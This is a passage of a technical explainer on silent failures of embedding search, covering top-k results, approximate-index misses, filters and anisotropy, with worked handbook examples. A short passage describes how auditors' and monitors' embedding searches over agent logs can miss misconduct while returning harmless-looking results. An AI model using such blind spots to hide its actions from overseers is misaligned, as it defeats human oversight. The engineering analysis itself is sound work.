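# Silent Failures of Embedding Search in AI Agents and Monitoring Systems

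## What is embedding search, and when does it fail silently?

Embedding search finds texts by meaning instead of by matching words. A model turns each stored text into a list of numbers, known as an embedding or a vector, and turns the query into another list of the same length. The search then returns the stored texts whose vectors lie closest to the query's vector. A search for "how do I get my money back" can therefore turn up a page headed "Refund policy", although the two have no word in common. Programmers use the method to supply language models with documents and to give AI agents a memory. (An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a search engine as it goes.)

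An embedding search returns the stored text closest to the query, even if that text is a poor match, in the same format and with the same kind of score as a good match. A silent retrieval failure is a search that misses the text the user needed but returns normal-looking results, with no sign that anything is missing.

### From text to vector

Embedding models accept only a limited length of input, so a program first cuts long documents into passages, called chunks, and each chunk gets its own vector. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the full design of Google's May 2026 embedding model, which is a good example of how a chunk becomes a vector. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, then computes a vector for each token based on that token and the ones before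 and after it. The model averages these vectors, and a final linear step converts the average into a vector of 3,072 numbers.

Closeness in meaning comes from training. Each training example pairs a query with a passage that suits it, and often adds a "hard negative", a passage that is wrong but easy to confuse with the right one. The right passages for other queries in the same batch serve as further wrong answers. For one query the training minimises

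loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ)) ]

where s⁺ is the query's similarity to the right passage, each s⁻ is its similarity to a wrong one, and τ is a constant that sets how much small differences count. The loss shrinks as the right passage pulls ahead of the others. If every similarity rose by the same amount, the fraction would not change at all, because the extra factor cancels. So this loss rewards a correct order among passages and fixes no score at which a passage starts to count as relevant. It also has no term for a question that nothing answers, since every training query arrives with a suitable passage.

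The similarity in that formula, and in most text search, is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(q, d) = (q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + …) / (length of q × length of d)

Cosine similarity ranges from −1 to 1. Google's *Embeddings* guide for developers explains that it compares the direction of two vectors and ignores their length. Many systems scale all vectors to length 1 beforehand, so the dot product of two vectors equals their cosine similarity.

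### Why the list is always full

Suppose a visitor's assistant program searches an office handbook containing three texts for "What is the Wi-Fi password for guests?" The vectors below are invented and have two numbers each to make the arithmetic easy to check. The query's vector is (4, 3), which has length 5.

| Stored text | Vector | Length | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Staff must change their Wi-Fi password every 90 days. | (3, 4) | 5 | (4×3 + 3×4) / (5×5) = 24/25 | 0.96 |
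| B. Guests must sign in at reception. | (2, 0) | 2 | (4×2 + 3×0) / (5×2) = 8/10 | 0.80 |
| C. The canteen opens at noon. | (0, 1) | 1 | (4×0 + 3×1) / (5×1) = 3/5 | 0.60 |

None of the three texts contains the password. The search sorts them by score and returns the top k, a number the programmer chose in advance. With k = 2 it returns A and B, and with k = 3 it also returns the canteen's hours. No step checks whether any text answers the question, and the top score of 0.96 looks like a success.

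Microsoft's *Create a vector query in Azure AI Search*, a guide to the company's search service, warns that a vector query returns the number of results requested, k, whenever the index holds that many documents, even if the query is nonsensical. A keyword search can return nothing when no document contains the term. The guide's sample query is for Azure services that support full text search. The sample response lists Azure Search with a score of 0.800, Azure Application Insights with 0.789 and Azure Media Services with 0.787. Only the first is a search product, but the highest and lowest scores differ by only about 0.013.

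*Semantics Delivery Network* (Hua and Xiao, 2026) contrasts top-k search with the caches that deliver web pages. A cache looks up an exact address and either has that page or reports a miss. Top-k search "always answers", so users have to estimate whether evidence is missing.

A minimum score is the obvious fix, and Microsoft offers one as a preview feature. In the handbook, a minimum cosine of 0.80 would remove the canteen text but leave two texts that do not help. Programmers also need to know that the score Azure displays is a transformed cosine, which Microsoft defines as 1 / (1 + (1 − cosine)). The canteen text's cosine of 0.60 would appear as 0.71, and a text at right angles to the query, with a cosine of 0, would appear as 0.50.

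### Three failures, one list

The current handbook is an example of the first kind of failure, an absent answer, in which no stored text answers the query but the search still returns k results. Adding the missing text may not help.

Suppose someone adds text D, "Lobby network key: heron-42". It contains what the guest needs, but its wording differs from the question's, and the model gives it the vector (4, −3). Its score is (16 − 9) / 25 = 0.28, the lowest of the four. This is a ranking miss, meaning that the needed text is in the store but its vector is not among the k nearest. *Semantic Recall for Vector Search* (Kuffo, Tsakalidou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an ambulance emoji that is relevant to a query but placed too far away by the embedding model. Even a search that compares the query with every vector misses the emoji.

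Now suppose the author had written D as "The guest Wi-Fi password is heron-42", with the vector (12, 5) and length 13. Its score would be 63/65, or 0.97, the highest in the list. An exact search, which compares the query with every stored vector, would put it first. That takes too long over millions of vectors, so large systems use approximate search, which uses a prebuilt structure to choose part of the index and examines only that part. If D lies outside that part, the result is an index miss, in which the search doesn't reach a needed vector that is among the nearest. *ANN Search* (2026) defines approximate search as finding a set of k vectors that approximates the true k nearest, so the next vector that the search did reach moves up, leaving no gap where D should have been.

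With k = 2, the three searches return this:

| Failure | Text with the password | Its true rank | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent answer | none | – | A (0.96), B (0.80) |
| Ranking miss | stored, score 0.28 | 4th of 4 | A (0.96), B (0.80) |
| Index miss | stored, score 0.97 | 1st of 4 | A (0.96), B (0.80) |

Each failure needs a different fix. If the answer is not in the collection, the system needs new documents or another source. If the answer is there but ranks too low, it needs a better embedding model or a reworded query. If the index misses a vector that should have ranked high, it needs a more thorough search of the same vectors. Someone who sees only the results cannot tell which fix is needed, and has no particular reason to suspect a failure.

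Many systems add a reranker, a slower model that reads the query together with each result and reorders the results. It can repair a ranking miss if the first search returns enough results to include the right text. With k = 4, the reranker would receive the "heron-42" text in last place and could move it to the top. With k = 2, it can only swap A and B. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) points out that engineers tune each of these stages to rank well, but none to detect its own misses, and that "a miss looks exactly like a hit". The paper's own index used keyword matching, so the problem isn't limited to embeddings. An ordinary question shares a word or two with something in any large collection, so keyword search also returns a full list.

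### Index recall is not relevance

Engineers do have a standard measure of how well approximate search works, and it is easy to mistake for a measure of whether users find what they need. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robustness*, give the usual definition:

Recall@K = |C ∩ G| / K

Here G is the set of the K nearest vectors according to exact search, and C is the set of K vectors that the approximate search returned. In the index miss above, G contains D and A while C contains A and B, so recall is 1/2. For the ranking miss and the absent answer, exact search returns A and B, the two nearest vectors, so recall is 1 even though the guest still doesn't have the password.

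In the wider study of search, "recall" means the share of relevant documents that a system finds. The term "index recall" distinguishes the measure based on vector distances from this one. The two are easy to confuse. For example, the *Indexing* page in the documentation for pgvector, an extension that adds vector search to the PostgreSQL database, describes exact search as providing "perfect recall". Exact search does find the nearest vectors, but a reader could easily take the phrase to mean that it finds every relevant document.

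The measure can also mislead in the other direction, by falling when the results are no less useful. If an approximate search of the original three-text handbook returned A and C instead of A and B, its index recall would drop to 1/2, though the guest would be no worse off for reading about the canteen. Kuffo and colleagues object to the measure because it penalises a search for leaving out irrelevant texts that lie close to the query.

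Search results also don't include index recall. Computing it requires an exact search for the same query, which approximate search is meant to avoid. Engineers therefore measure recall on a set of test queries and rely on the average. An index with an average recall of 0.95 may find all, some or none of the nearest vectors for a given query.

### People, programs and overseers

Search engines were developed for people, who make up for bad results. *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (2026) cites eye-tracking and click studies that found people start at the top of the list and trust higher-ranked results more. That habit has risks, but a person who wants the guest password sees in a second or two that A is about staff and B is about the front desk, then tries other words or asks the receptionist.

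A program that calls the same search usually copies all k texts into a language model's prompt without checking them. The model may detect that the texts do not answer the question, but how often this happens varies greatly between models. An empty list would at least be a sign that the search had found nothing useful. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about the commercial web services that agents call as tools. These are not embedding searches, but the paper similarly argues that a careful user would suspect an empty result and not a large, plausible one.

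The users that matter most here are retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, agents with memory, and overseers. In RAG, a language model answers a question from texts that a search has placed in its prompt. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (Baidya, 2026) describes the usual steps: the query becomes a vector, an approximate search picks the top k texts from a vector database, a reranker may reorder them, and the language model writes the answer. Agent memory works in much the same way, but the store holds the agent's own notes and past conversations. What the store contains can differ from what the agent can recall, and *MemAudit* (2026) tests the two separately, by dumping the entire store and by running the normal top-k search. Overseers are the people and automated systems that check what AI systems do, including monitors, auditors and content filters. Google lists spam detection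 and anomaly detection among the uses of embeddings, and overseers can use them in similar ways. An auditor can search an agent's logs for messages that resemble a description of some misconduct, and a filter can compare each new message with stored examples of forbidden ones. Someone looking for a password can see when the results don't include it, but an auditor who gets a full list of harmless results can't tell from the list whether the logs contain no misconduct or the search missed it.

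## How often does an approximate index miss the nearest vectors?

Index misses are easier to count than the other silent failures because an exact search reveals them, apart from small numerical errors. Engineers learn little from the average miss rate because they adjust the index until its average recall reaches a target such as 0.9 or 0.99. This tuning doesn't control how the misses are distributed across queries, and in some indexes a few percent of queries lose all their nearest vectors.

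### How a graph index loses a neighbour

Most approximate indexes are either graphs or partitions. The best-known graph index, HNSW (Hierarchical Navigable Small World), links each stored vector to a limited number of nearby vectors, and a search follows these links. *Graph-based Nearest Neighbors with Dynamic Updates via Random Walks* (2025) describes HNSW as a stack of such graphs. The bottom layer holds every vector, and each layer above holds a random subset of the layer below. The search starts at the top, moves to the linked vector closest to the query, and drops down a layer when no link leads closer. The sparse upper layers let it cover long distances in a few steps.

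The search is more thorough on the bottom layer, where it keeps a list of the closest vectors found so far. The programmer sets the list's maximum length, called the search breadth or ef. *ANNLib* (Shen, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the search updates this list. At each step, the search takes the closest vector on the list whose links it has not yet followed, adds the vectors those links lead to, and cuts the list back to the ef closest. It stops when it has followed the links of every vector on the list.

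The guest is again looking for the Wi-Fi password, this time in a slightly larger handbook with links invented for this example. The search starts at text E, and k is 2.

| Text | Score | Links to |
|---|---|---|
| E. Welcome to the office. | 0.30 | F, G |
| F. How to choose a password. | 0.70 | E, A, B |
| G. Services in the lobby. | 0.50 | E, D |
| A. Staff must change their Wi-Fi password every 90 days. | 0.96 | F, B |
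| B. Guests must sign in at reception. | 0.80 | F, A |
| D. The guest Wi-Fi password is heron-42. | 0.97 | G |

With an ef of 2, the search follows E's links and finds F and G, which push E off the list. F scores higher than G, so the search follows F's links next and finds A and B, which push F and G off the list. A and B link to nothing new, so the search stops and returns them. It never compares the query with D, because the only path to D runs through G. With an ef of 3, G still drops off the list before the search follows its link. With an ef of 4, G stays on the list, and the search follows its link to D, the best match.

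A larger ef therefore finds more of the nearest vectors but takes longer. Zhang and Miller (2025), in *Distribution-Aware Exploration for Adaptive HNSW Search*, give the default values as 40 in pgvector and 16 in Faiss, a widely used search library. Some queries have low recall even at a very large ef. Wang and colleagues traced several at an ef of 4,096 and found that each walk had entered the wrong region of the graph and stopped at a local optimum, where no link led closer to the query.

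### How a partition index loses a neighbour

A partition index, usually called IVF (for "inverted file"), sorts the vectors into groups in advance and stores the centre of each group. A search compares the query with the centres, then checks every vector in the few closest groups. The number of groups it checks, n_probe, serves the same purpose as ef in HNSW.

The losses occur near the borders between groups. Suppose the texts lie along a line. One group holds texts at 0, 2 and 4, so its centre is at 2. Another holds texts at 5.6, 9.7 and 11.7, so its centre is at 9. A query at 5.2 is 3.2 from the first centre and 3.8 from the second. A search that opens only the group with the nearest centre returns the text at 4, which is 1.2 away. It misses the text at 5.6, which is only 0.4 away, because that text is in the second group.

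Opening a few more groups makes misses much less common. Wang and colleagues divided 10 million image vectors into 10,000 groups. Searching one group found at least one of the ten nearest vectors for 75% of queries, and searching eight raised this to 98%.

### What an average hides

Suppose an engineer tests an index with 1,000 queries and k = 10. An average recall of 0.99 means that the index missed 100 of the 10,000 nearest vectors. Perhaps 100 queries missed one vector each, which hardly anyone would notice. But the same average fits an index that answers 990 queries perfectly and finds nothing for the other ten:

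(990 × 1 + 10 × 0) / 1,000 = 0.99

Wang and colleagues propose a measure that separates the two cases:

Robustness-δ@K = (number of queries with Recall@K ≥ δ) / (number of queries)

The threshold δ is the lowest recall acceptable for an application. With δ = 0.1 and K = 10, a query passes if the index returns at least one of its ten nearest vectors. The first index above scores 1.00 and the second 0.99.

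Their experiments show that the second case is realistic. They set several indexes to an average recall of about 0.9 and searched MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million passages with about 6,900 test questions. DiskANN, a graph index, found all ten nearest vectors for 76.6% of the questions and none for 4.8%. ScaNN, a partition index with the same average, found none for about 0.9%. Across four datasets, recall fell below 0.1 for 3.4 to 7.6 times as many queries with graph indexes as with partition indexes. Graph indexes also had more queries with perfect or nearly perfect recall, which is why the averages were equal.

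HNSW, a graph index, also returned worse matches when it failed. Wang and colleagues looked at queries with a recall of 0.3 or less on a collection of images searched by text. More than 41% of the vectors that HNSW returned for these queries were outside the true top 100, compared with under 2% for IVFFlat, the plain form of IVF. When a partition index misses the best text, it usually returns something nearby, while a graph index may return texts from a different part of the collection.

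Zhang and Miller found a similar spread when they used HNSW to retrieve the 1,000 nearest passages in MS MARCO. Average recall was 0.97, but recall was below 0.9 for about 1,000 of the 6,900 queries. They connect this unevenness to anisotropy, the tendency of embeddings to crowd into a few directions. To aim for a target recall, they set ef separately for each query after the search has measured its first few distances, but this doesn't guarantee that the query reaches the target.

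### Familiar and unfamiliar queries

Engineers need test queries to tune an index, but a new index has no record of real ones, so they often use some of the stored vectors instead. This can mislead them, because a user's question and the passage that answers it can have rather different embeddings.

In *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases*, Loh and Lee (2026) tuned HNSW, IVF and a compressed version of IVF to an average recall of 0.99 and counted the queries whose recall fell below that. With k = 100, a query's recall is below 0.99 when the index misses at least two of the 100 nearest vectors.

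On three collections where the test queries came from the same source as the tuning queries, 5.0% to 19.2% of queries had recall below 0.99. Many of these searches would still have been usable, since a query that finds 98 of its 100 nearest vectors counts as a failure here. The results for unfamiliar queries were worse. For three other collections, two of images searched by text and one of documents searched with users' questions, Loh and Lee tuned indexes on stored vectors and then tested them with real queries. Between 51.4% and 99.6% of queries had recall below 0.99, and between 8.1% and 95.8% had recall below 0.9. In one image collection, IVF's average recall for the ten nearest vectors was 0.37.

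The mismatch was the cause. When Loh and Lee tuned the same indexes on 1,000 real queries, the share below 0.99 returned to between 4.5% and 18.7% wherever the index reached the target average. Some indexes never reached it. On one image collection, HNSW stayed below 0.99 for the top 100 even at its largest setting. These figures vary widely and depend on the collections chosen, so they don't reliably predict results for any particular document store. They are still a strong reason to save real queries for tuning and to distrust recall figures measured with stored texts.

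### A catalogue that outgrew its settings

An index can also become poorly tuned as it grows. In *Building a research-software catalog with a coding agent*, Yoshimi, Terasaki and Yamada (2026) describe a question-answering agent they are developing for MateriApps, a Japanese portal for materials-science software. The agent uses an HNSW index to search passages from the portal and the programs' documentation.

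When the Japanese index held about 20,000 passages, every test question had a correct result in the top five. At about 73,000 passages, the share fell to 95.0%. The developers then widened the search by raising the ef setting from the library's default of 100 to 500, and the share rose to 99.0%. Widening the search doesn't change the vectors or the questions, so at least four of the five lost percentage points were index misses. The remaining point could be ranking misses, because more passages were competing for the top five places, or index misses that the wider search did not fix.

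The developers repeated the comparison on a cleaned index of 49,485 Japanese and English passages. The wider search raised the top-five rate from 91.4% to 94.9% for Japanese questions and from 88.0% to 92.0% for English ones. Most of the losses at the default setting were in questions about a single program, such as its licence or how to use it. The test questions were generated automatically, so the rates for real users may differ.

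The same project also lost passages that no value of ef could recover. The portal listed two programs twice, and a cleaning rule meant to remove boilerplate deleted any passage that appeared under more than one entry. For one program, this removed all 22 installation pages. The benchmark did not detect the loss because it counted any passage from the right program as correct, and a README passage had survived. The developers discovered the problem when a user asked how to install the program.

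### Deletions and insertions

HNSW has no natural way to delete a vector, since other vectors may depend on the deleted vector's links. In the handbook above, deleting G would remove the only path to D. The password would still be in the store, and an exact search would still find it, but no walk could reach it at any value of ef.

The usual workaround is a "tombstone", a mark on a deleted vector that lets searches pass through it but keeps it out of the results. According to *Graph-based Nearest Neighbors with Dynamic Updates via Random Walks*, tombstones preserve recall by keeping the graph's paths, but they use memory and slow searches as they accumulate, so operators periodically rebuild the whole index. Removing vectors without repairing the graph avoids the extra memory use and slowdown but lowers recall, especially after many deletions.

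hnswlib, a common HNSW library, can also reuse a deleted vector's place for a new one and rearrange the links around it. Xiao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing HNSW Index for Real-Time Updates*, found that this leaves some vectors with no incoming links. They repeatedly deleted a random 5% of a standard test collection and inserted the same vectors again. After about 3,000 rounds, between 3% and 4% of the vectors were unreachable and recall had fallen by about 3%. Raising ef did not help. This is slow decay: a store that replaced 5% of its contents every day would need eight years to get through 3,000 rounds. But the damage is permanent until someone repairs or rebuilds the index, and it affects the same texts on every search.

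Xiao and colleagues suggest finding the lost vectors by requesting as many results as the index has vectors and checking which ones are missing. They would put the missing vectors in a small backup index and have later searches query both indexes.

Changes in the collection's contents can do harm much sooner. Loh and Lee tuned four indexes to an average recall of 0.99 on an image collection. In each of five rounds, they then inserted 10% new vectors and deleted the oldest 10%. The new vectors arrived cluster by cluster, so the updates changed the mix of vectors in the collection as well as the links in the indexes.

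| Index | Queries below 0.99 before | After five updates |
|---|---|---|
| IVF-Flat (partition) | 13.5% | 22.3% |
| FreshDiskANN (graph) | 13.8% | 20.0% |
| hnswlib (graph) | 11.1% | 16.7% |
| Quake (partition) | 7.9% | 17.5% |

The results for FreshDiskANN and Quake are more surprising because both are built for changing collections. Quake takes a recall target as a setting and adjusts how many groups of vectors it searches to meet it. An agent that adds notes and drops old ones creates similar conditions, and its owner would have to measure recall again from time to time to notice a change.

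### Filters that break the path

Many searches apply a filter, such as a date range or a list of documents the user is allowed to read. A filter can split a graph index into disconnected pieces even if nothing has been deleted.

Standard HNSW handles a filter by walking through vectors whether or not they pass, then returning only those that do. If 1% of vectors pass, the walk takes roughly 100 times as many steps to fill its list of results. A faster method, ACORN-1, walks only through vectors that pass, looking up to two links ahead. Lucene, Weaviate, Qdrant and Vespa have adopted versions of it. With a strict filter, however, the vectors that pass may have no links to each other. According to *NaviX* (2025), looking two links ahead stops helping once too few vectors within that distance pass.

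*RACORN* (Kim and Choe, 2026) compared the two methods on three collections of 1 to 100 million vectors, with random filters, k = 100 and ef = 100. The ranges below cover the three collections.

| Share of vectors that pass | ACORN-1 recall | ACORN-1 queries with fewer than k results | HNSW recall | HNSW median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.63–0.73 | 0.3–1.1% | 0.91–0.96 | 30–65 ms |
| 1% | 0.38–0.41 | 2.4–10.5% | 0.94–0.97 | 77–139 ms |
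| 0.5% | 0.12–0.17 | 13–48% | 0.95–0.98 | 146–227 ms |
| 0.1% | about 0.004 | 100% | 0.97–0.99 | 590–755 ms |

The second row arguably shows the most dangerous case. When 1% of vectors pass the filter, ACORN-1 misses about 60% of the true neighbours but still returns a full list for roughly 90% of queries or more. When only 0.1% pass, it finds almost nothing, but every list comes back short, which a program can detect. Kim and Choe tested their own version of ACORN-1, and each of the four search systems implements it differently, so these figures do not apply directly to those products.

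Their method, RACORN-1, lets the search move through vectors that fail the filter when it runs out of ones that pass, but never returns them. It reached a recall of 0.95 on every collection they swept, at all filters of 3% or lower. At a filter of 1% and a recall of 0.9, it was 1.3 to 8.4 times faster than HNSW.

Partition indexes have no paths to break, and *Curator* (2026) describes them as immune to this breakdown, but they can still lose recall. *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (2026) measured lower recall under stricter filters for both HNSW and IVFFlat. The database Milvus was an exception because it combines several methods. When few texts pass the filter, the nearest ones are further from the query, and more of them fall in groups that the index does not search.

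### Do a few missed neighbours matter?

Loh and Lee, citing earlier studies, argue that missing some neighbours does little harm in RAG and recommendation systems because the results these systems use are interchangeable. For example, if five passages give the boiling point of ethanol, a system can miss two of them and still retrieve the answer.

Wang and colleagues' results partly support Loh and Lee, but their conclusion is less reassuring. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, answer the MS MARCO questions from ten retrieved passages. With exact search, it got 76.7% right. On questions with a recall of 0.4, it kept more than 91% of its exact-search accuracy, so missing six of the ten nearest passages did little damage. It kept 70% at a recall of 0.2 and only 40% at 0.1.

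The number of queries that fall to the bottom of the range is therefore what matters, and average recall is a poor guide to it. ScaNN with an average recall of 0.90 and DiskANN with an average of 0.96 gave the same answer accuracy, 74.9%. An engineer comparing averages would have picked DiskANN, which was slower. Still, 74.9% is less than two percentage points below exact search, so someone who cares about overall accuracy can reasonably side with Loh and Lee here.

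Wang and colleagues also tested agents that search Wikipedia in several steps to answer harder questions. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, 55.5% of answers were correct and based on retrieved text when the agent used exact search, 54.2% with IVFFlat and 53.0% with HNSW at a similar average recall. Ordinary accuracy showed less of this gap, because the model sometimes answered from what it had learned in training when the search failed. When the first search failed, the agent sent new queries for more than 60% of questions, but two-thirds of those retries also found nothing relevant.

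The interchangeability argument fails when only one stored text can answer the query. A guest needs the one text with the password, and an auditor may need the one log entry that records a theft. Loh and Lee make this point themselves about legal document review and image copy detection, where each missed copy keeps circulating. They also computed the five most common tags among each query's results, as a database might. An index with an average recall of 0.99 gave a different answer from exact search for up to 27% of queries.

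### A guarantee for each query

Loh and Lee's response is an index called PQR-Search, for "per-query recall search". For a target recall τ and a failure probability δ, it guarantees for every query q that

Pr[Recall(q) < τ] ≤ δ

HNSW and ordinary IVF cannot promise this, because they have no information about the vectors they skip. PQR-Search runs a cheap check on those vectors too. It stores each vector's position relative to the centre of its group, applies a random rotation, and keeps a short code with one bit per coordinate, recording only whether the number is positive or negative. A search then goes as follows:

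1. It opens the two nearest groups, computes exact distances inside them, and takes the k-th smallest as a radius. All of the true k nearest vectors must lie within that radius.
2. For the remaining vectors, it rules out those that simple geometry places outside the radius. For the rest it uses the codes to estimate how close each vector is, and discards a vector only if it would lie outside the radius even after a safety margin for error.
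3. It computes exact distances for the few vectors that survive, shrinking the radius as it goes, and returns the k closest.

The search discards a true neighbour only when an estimate is wrong by more than the margin. Because the rotation is random, the size of these errors follows a known distribution for any data and any query. The designers can therefore choose a margin so that the search discards any given true neighbour with probability at most β.

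With k = 100, τ = 0.9 and δ = 0.01, the search may miss up to 10 neighbours and fails if it misses 11 or more. PQR-Search sets β = δ × 11/100 = 0.0011, so the expected number of misses is at most 100 × 0.0011 = 0.11. By Markov's inequality, the chance of 11 or more misses is at most 0.11/11 = 0.01.

The guarantee's probability is over the random choice of rotation, not the choice of queries, so it applies equally to unfamiliar and familiar queries. The guarantee also holds after updates. Adding a vector requires computing only that vector's code, deleting one requires only marking it, and a filter works like a temporary deletion. In 4,176,000 test searches with various targets below 1, the guarantee failed 45 times, far less often than it allows.

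The guarantee holds only if queries and updates do not depend on the rotation. Someone who knows the rotation can insert vectors that the search is certain to discard. In a small synthetic test, Loh and Lee did this and made 67 of 68 queries fail. The operator therefore has to keep the random seed secret. A failed query may keep failing when repeated, until the operator draws a new rotation.

On one processor thread, PQR-Search took 2.5 times as long per query as an HNSW index tuned to an average recall of 0.99. When both handled queries in batches, HNSW processed 1.3 times as many per second. However, between 3.3% and 29.2% of test queries still had recall below 0.99 with that HNSW index. When the competing indexes were tuned so that at most 1% of queries fell short, PQR-Search was 2.9 times faster on one thread for unfamiliar queries than the fastest alternative that met the target. For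 familiar queries on two collections of 100 million vectors, HNSW was 4.8 times faster than PQR-Search.

A delay of a few milliseconds matters little in an auditor's search. But the guarantee covers only index misses, not ranking misses.

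## Why can unrelated texts get high similarity scores?

An unrelated text can have a cosine of 0.8 with the query even in an exact search. Many embedding models produce vectors that all point in roughly the same direction, so any two texts have a fairly high cosine whatever they are about. Researchers call this anisotropy and usually measure it as the average cosine between randomly chosen texts, which is close to 0 if the vectors point evenly in all directions and close to 1 if they lie in a narrow cone.

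### Where the idea came from

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured word vectors inside BERT, ELMo and GPT-2, three early language models that give a word a different vector in each sentence. In GPT-2, two random words had an average cosine similarity of roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. A similarity score therefore means little without the average for random words as a baseline. If that average is 0.99, two uses of the same word with a cosine of 0.95 are less alike than an average pair of random words.

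Gao, He and colleagues (2019) offered an explanation in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*. A model that predicts the next word compares a vector for the context with a vector for every word in its vocabulary. Training moves the correct word's vector towards the context vector and all the others away from it. A rare word is almost never the correct one, so nearly every context pushes its vector away. Most words in a vocabulary are rare, and their vectors all receive much the same pushes, so they end up close together.

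### How crowded are embedding models now?

Those two studies examined models trained to predict words. Embedding training works against crowding, because its loss pushes each query's vector away from the wrong passages. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured 19 models of both kinds, including these six:

| Model | Trained to produce embeddings | Average cosine of random texts | Share of variance in the largest dimension |
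|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | no | 0.996 | 41.1% |
| BERT-base | no | 0.549 | 1.5% |
| E5-large | yes | 0.696 | 0.2% |
| E5-Mistral-7B | yes | 0.406 | 2.6% |
| BGE-large | yes | 0.308 | 0.2% |
| all-mpnet-base | yes | 0.016 | 0.3% |

The amount of crowding varies among embedding models, from almost none to more than in BERT, partly because of the constant τ in the training loss from the first section. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) notes that the E5 models use a τ of 0.01. At that setting, a right passage scoring 0.85 outweighs a wrong one scoring 0.80 by a factor of exp(0.05/0.01), or about 148. The loss is then small, so training does little to spread the scores further.

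The newest models in Parupudi's comparison date from 2024, so anyone using a later one should measure its average cosine, which takes only a sample of random pairs. The sample should come from the collection being searched. In *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (2026), embeddings from the SBERT family had an average cosine of 0.3 to 0.5, perhaps partly because invoices resemble one another.

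Models without embedding training still produce vectors that are very close together. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) reports average similarity scores of 0.78 to 0.98 for four Turkish language models. MoganBert-TR itself had the highest average, and it scored only 0.24 out of 1 for ranking quality when its developers used its raw vectors for search.

### A shared component raises every score

Suppose a query and a text have these vectors, each of length 1:

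query = (√0.8, √0.2, 0)
text = (√0.8, 0, √0.2)

The first number is the same in both. It could stand for anything the whole collection has in common, such as being short English sentences about an office. The other two numbers hold what is specific to each text, and here they have nothing in common. The cosine is

√0.8 × √0.8 + √0.2 × 0 + 0 × √0.2 = 0.8

so the entire score comes from the shared part. If the specific parts do match to some degree, with a cosine of r between them, the score becomes

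cos = 0.8 + 0.2 × r

To see how this affects a search, suppose the office handbook scores from the first section are the values of r, and a different embedding model adds the same shared component to the query and every text.

| Stored text | Specific match (r) | Score with the shared component |
|---|---|---|
| A. Staff must change their Wi-Fi password every 90 days. | 0.96 | 0.992 |
| B. Guests must sign in at reception. | 0.80 | 0.960 |
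| C. The canteen opens at noon. | 0.60 | 0.920 |
| D. Lobby network key: heron-42 | 0.28 | 0.856 |

The ranking is the same as before. Herman (2026) proves in *Closed Forms and Synthetic Twins* that this holds for a shared component of any size, as long as every vector has the same amount of it. But fixed score thresholds no longer work as they did. A minimum score of 0.80 used to remove the canteen text and now removes nothing. Raising the minimum to 0.96 would restore the old cut-off, but a programmer would need to know the size of the shared component to work that out.

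### When the order changes too

Real texts don't all have the same amount of the shared component. If it makes up a share s_q of the query's squared length and s_d of the text's, Herman's formula for the score becomes

cos = √(s_q × s_d) + √((1 − s_q) × (1 − s_d)) × r

Suppose the handbook also contains the sentence "This handbook is for everyone in the office." It has little specific content, so its share is 0.95, and its specific match with the Wi-Fi question is only 0.2. With the query's share still at 0.8, its score is

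√0.76 + √0.01 × 0.2 = 0.872 + 0.020 = 0.892

That puts it above the text with the password, which scored 0.856 even though its specific match was better, at 0.28. A bland text can rank highly for many unrelated queries this way, which is one way a text can become a hub.

The order can also change when a few dimensions vary much more than the rest. The vectors (100, 1, 2, 3) and (100, 3, 2, 1) have a cosine of 10,010/10,014, or 0.9996, because the first number is so much larger than the others. A rank-based measure replaces each number with its position in order of size, giving (4, 1, 2, 3) and (4, 3, 2, 1), and then computes the correlation between the two lists, which is 0.2. The large number now counts only as the highest rank, so the disagreement among the other numbers lowers the score.

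Parupudi tested when such measures do better than cosine, using 19 ways of comparing vectors on seven datasets of sentence pairs with human labels. On the ten models that spread their variance well, the best alternative improved the rank correlation with the labels by an average of 0.001. On the nine where one dimension held more than 1% of the variance, it improved the correlation by 0.055 over cosine's average of 0.324. Across the 19 models, the share of variance in the largest dimension had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the size of the gain.

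Parupudi tested whether the dominant directions were the cause by removing the top ten from each crowded model. Cosine's average rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the alternatives' advantage over cosine shrank by 87%. Removing ten random directions shrank it by only 10%. On the well-spread models, removing the top ten made cosine slightly worse because those directions held useful information.

A high average cosine similarity and a dominant dimension are therefore separate problems, although people call both "anisotropy". E5-large gives random pairs of texts an average cosine similarity of 0.70, but its largest dimension accounts for only 0.2% of the variance, and cosine similarity ranks texts as well as any alternative. The texts in the datasets are short and mostly English, so the results may not carry over to searches of long documents.

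Some evidence also links a high average cosine to fragile rankings. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) altered the queries given to seven embedding models. On MS MARCO, models with a higher average cosine lost more ranking quality when the queries contained misspellings (a correlation of 0.91) or synonyms (0.97). However, seven models is a small sample. Training a model to lower its average cosine also brought no consistent improvement, so a high average may be a useful warning sign without being the cause.

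### What does a cosine of 0.8 mean?

If similarity scores rank pairs of texts mostly correctly but the values are off, an obvious remedy is to convert them to the scale of human ratings. Tacheny did this with the STS Benchmark, a set of sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity. Pairs that one model gave a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 on a scale from 0 to 1, while pairs that another model gave the same cosine averaged 0.189.

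The method fits a separate curve for each of six embedding models, using 5,749 rated pairs. The simplest of the three curves Tacheny tried is an S-shaped function of the cosine s:

g(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a × s + b)))

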